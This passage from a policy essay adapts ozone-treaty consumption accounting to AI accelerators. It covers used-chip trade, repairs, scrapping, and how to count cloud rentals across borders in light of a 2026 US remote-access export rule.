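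The rule that the ozone parties abandoned would suit chips better. If countries count used accelerators like new ones, B has to fit the ones it buys from A under its ceiling, and A gets room to replace them. How much room A gets depends on their weights. If they are old models with a weight of 0.3, selling 500 makes room for only 150 new ones with a weight of 1. An old accelerator should keep the weight it had when new, because age alone does not make it much slower.

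Counting used accelerators also gives members a reason to sell them to each other rather than to countries outside the agreement. A cannot subtract accelerators that it sells to a non-member, but selling them to B would give it room for 500. This is a weak deterrent for a country that does not plan to buy more accelerators, because the old ones counted against its ceiling years ago. Only an export ban would stop it from selling its whole stock to non-members.

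Decision IV/24 excludes used chemicals from a country's consumption, except in the base year of developing countries. A developing country that imported 20 tonnes of used CFC in its base year could therefore have a higher baseline, while its later imports of used CFC did not count towards its consumption. A chip agreement should treat used chips the same way in the baseline and in later years.

### Repairs, returns and scrap

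Under the ozone definitions, reclamation means reprocessing a recovered chemical until it meets a set performance standard, and reclaimed material does not count as production. By analogy, a repaired accelerator should not count as production either. The rules below extend this approach to other cases. They are inferences, since neither the ozone texts nor the AI treaty drafts provide them for chips.

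| Event | Effect on consumption | Effect on installed stock |
|---|---|---|
| Repair at home | None | None once it works again |
| Repair abroad, with the same serial number back within six months | None | It stays in the owner's country |
| Failure under warranty, with a new accelerator as replacement | The new one counts, and the destruction of the failed one earns a deduction | The new one replaces the failed one |
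| Scrapping | None | It falls once the owner proves destruction |
| Export for scrapping | None if the recipient destroys it within 90 days, otherwise the same as a used sale | It falls once the recipient proves destruction |

Under the repair rule, a company does not need an allowance to get its own accelerator back. The rule also avoids distorting annual consumption figures when a chip leaves for repair in December and returns in January. If the accelerator does not come back in time, both countries should record the trip as an ordinary export and import.

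Warranty replacements need a deduction because the maker's country could otherwise use up its ceiling on broken chips. Suppose American buyers return 20 failed accelerators to Taiwan, which makes and sends back 20 replacements. The United States imports 20 and exports 20, so its consumption does not change. But Taiwan has produced 20, exported 20 and imported 20, so its consumption is 20 even though it has gained no working chips. Deducting the failed accelerators when they are destroyed would bring its consumption back to zero. If the manufacturer instead repairs them and resells them abroad, Taiwan subtracts them as exports.

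This deduction should apply only to early failures, perhaps in the first year, and the replacement should have no higher weight than the original. Otherwise, owners could claim that old accelerators had failed whenever they wanted new ones.

The Montreal Protocol deducts destroyed chemicals from production, whatever year they were made. Destroying an old tonne of CFCs stops it from leaking, so the deduction makes sense there. It makes less sense for AI chips, because destroying a worn-out chip prevents only the little computing it had left to do.

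Suppose a country has a ceiling of 100 new accelerators a year and scraps 80 old ones every year. With a deduction for scrapping, it could import 180 a year, and its stock would grow by 100 a year indefinitely. Without the deduction, it could import 100, and its stock would grow by 20 a year, until it was scrapping as many as it bought. The deduction would therefore turn a limit on new accelerators into a limit on how fast the stock grows. It belongs in an account of the stock, because scrapping an accelerator reduces that total.

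In either account, scrapping has to be irreversible. The Ozone Secretariat's instructions define destruction as the permanent transformation or decomposition of all or a significant part of a chemical. For an accelerator, the equivalent would be crushing or shredding the package in front of a witness who records the serial number. Unplugging it or taking it out of its server would not qualify, because someone could use it again.

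### Renting accelerators in another country

A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia and use them over the internet from Beijing. The accelerators count toward Malaysia's consumption when they arrive there, and China's consumption does not change because no hardware enters China. The trade records are correct, but they do not show who uses the chips.

This kind of rental appears to be common. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The estimate is rough, and some of that capacity may be ordinary servers running online shops or video apps rather than accelerators training AI models. Malaysia could not easily check, because it does not require data centres to disclose their end users.

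Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits each partner's Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services it offers. Because the limit is a percentage, a partner that doubles in size can also double what it rents to Chinese companies.

Figures for smuggling do not include these rentals. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, uses trade statistics to estimate how many AI servers reach China. Its estimates leave out accelerators that Malaysian companies buy and rent to users elsewhere. According to the article, Chinese companies may also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Montreal formula would count the accelerators in those data centres as American consumption.

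For years, US export rules did not cover rented computing. The law firm Wiley traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS repeated this position in 2014. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

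The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further in November, with the same rule that introduced licences for Malaysia and four other countries. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. A data centre may provide about 760 H100-equivalents to Chinese and other restricted customers without approval. At half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, these would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement prohibits training at that level.

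The test depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides on applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies on this scale after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need a licence. A trade account has no similar provision, because the entry for an accelerator stays the same when its users change.

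BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), there is room to dispute several of the rule's claims about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access.

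It is too early to know how much the rule will reduce renting, but the market has reacted. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Any chips they sell abroad will join the trade in used accelerators.

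### Counting by location or by user

Counting accelerators where they are installed makes the account much easier to check. Inspectors can visit a building and read serial numbers without needing to know what the accelerators are doing. The host government also has physical control of the machines, so it can cut the power, seize them or order the operator to disconnect a customer. A company that rents computing in Malaysia can lose it through a decision by the Malaysian government or, as the new rule shows, by the US government. If the company had the same accelerators at home, only its own government could take them away.

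However, a location-based ceiling can fail to limit the companies it was meant for. If China's ceiling were 40 accelerators, a Chinese company could rent 1,000 abroad without China exceeding it. The host country's own companies might suffer instead, because accelerators used by foreign customers would count toward the host's ceiling. Kokeritz argued for "net use" of CFCs on the grounds that users are responsible because their demand drives production, and this reasoning applies well here.

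Counting rented computing by who uses it fits an agreement that aims to limit who trains powerful AI models, but governments would need the cloud providers' records. Those records may list a company in Singapore as the paying customer without showing that it resells the computing to someone in China. Customers will also object to telling a foreign government how much computing they use, let alone what they use it for.

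Large customers can also divide their rentals among providers. On a plain reading of the US rule, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100-equivalents from each of ten unlinked data centres, 7,000 in all, without any of them exceeding the threshold. Using these chips together for one training run would be harder than using 7,000 in one place, but they could serve many users or run many smaller experiments. A limit on each user's total rentals would catch this if all ten providers reported to the same office.

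SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese AI companies may respond to the rule by training models at home and running them abroad. An agreement might accept this if it limited only training, but would not if it limited all computing. The question of how to treat remote use would become more pressing if chips were consolidated in declared data centres, as some have proposed, because more owners would then use their accelerators from a distance.

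### Could a second ledger subtract rentals?

The subtraction works on paper. A second ledger could treat renting to foreigners as an export of computing and renting from abroad as an import:

computing used = computing installed + computing rented from abroad − computing rented to foreigners

Suppose the world's only accelerators are the 1,000 in the example with all five countries inside the agreement, and all are installed for a full year. Malaysia has 60 of them and rents 30 to a Chinese company and 10 to an American one.

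| Hypothetical accelerators over one year | Installed | Rented from abroad | Rented to foreigners | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| United States | 890 | 10 | 0 | 900 |
| Malaysia | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| China | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 1,000 |

The rentals cancel out, so the total equals the number installed. The total is the same if a Singapore company rents the 30 from Malaysia and rents them on to China, because Singapore records 30 in and 30 out, as with re-exported goods. If China were outside the agreement, Malaysia could leave the 30 in its own figure, as with exports to non-members.

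But this ledger has to start from the installed stock rather than from consumption, because an accelerator enters a country once but can be rented out every year. Suppose Malaysia imports 60 accelerators in the first year and none in the next four, and rents out 40 in each of the five years. If governments subtracted rentals from consumption, Malaysia's five-year total would be 60 − 200, or −140, even though it had 60 accelerators throughout and kept 20 for its own use.

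The ledger also has to record how long accelerators are rented. Renting 120 accelerators for three months uses as much computing capacity as renting 30 for a year, so both would count as 30 accelerator-years. Providers already record hours for billing, which makes this easier. Unrented accelerators would stay in the host's figure.

Deciding what counts as renting is harder. If someone in China queries an AI model running on an accelerator in Texas, recording each answer as an export of computing would be absurd. The ozone treaty's exclusion for manufactured products suggests a sensible line, under which renting out accelerators counts as an export but selling a finished model's answers does not. Some services would still fall between the two, such as letting a customer retrain a provider's model on the customer's own data.

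False claims would be a worse problem for rentals than for hardware exports. A provider in Malaysia could falsely report renting its last 20 accelerators to a company in Thailand, which would lower Malaysia's figure to zero. Inspectors could expose a false export by finding the chips still in Malaysia, but rented accelerators are supposed to be there, so finding them would prove nothing. Thailand could refuse to accept the entry, but its officials would have only the customer's word and the provider's records as evidence. A Thai company that really was using the accelerators would have a reason to deny it, because the rental would count against Thailand's ceiling.

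For now, a rental ledger would be more useful for gathering information than for setting national ceilings. Providers could report every customer above a certain size to a central office, which would add up each corporate group's contracts across all countries. This would identify a company with ten contracts for 700 H100-equivalents each. Governments could then limit the largest users through licences while basing national ceilings on hardware, which inspectors can count.
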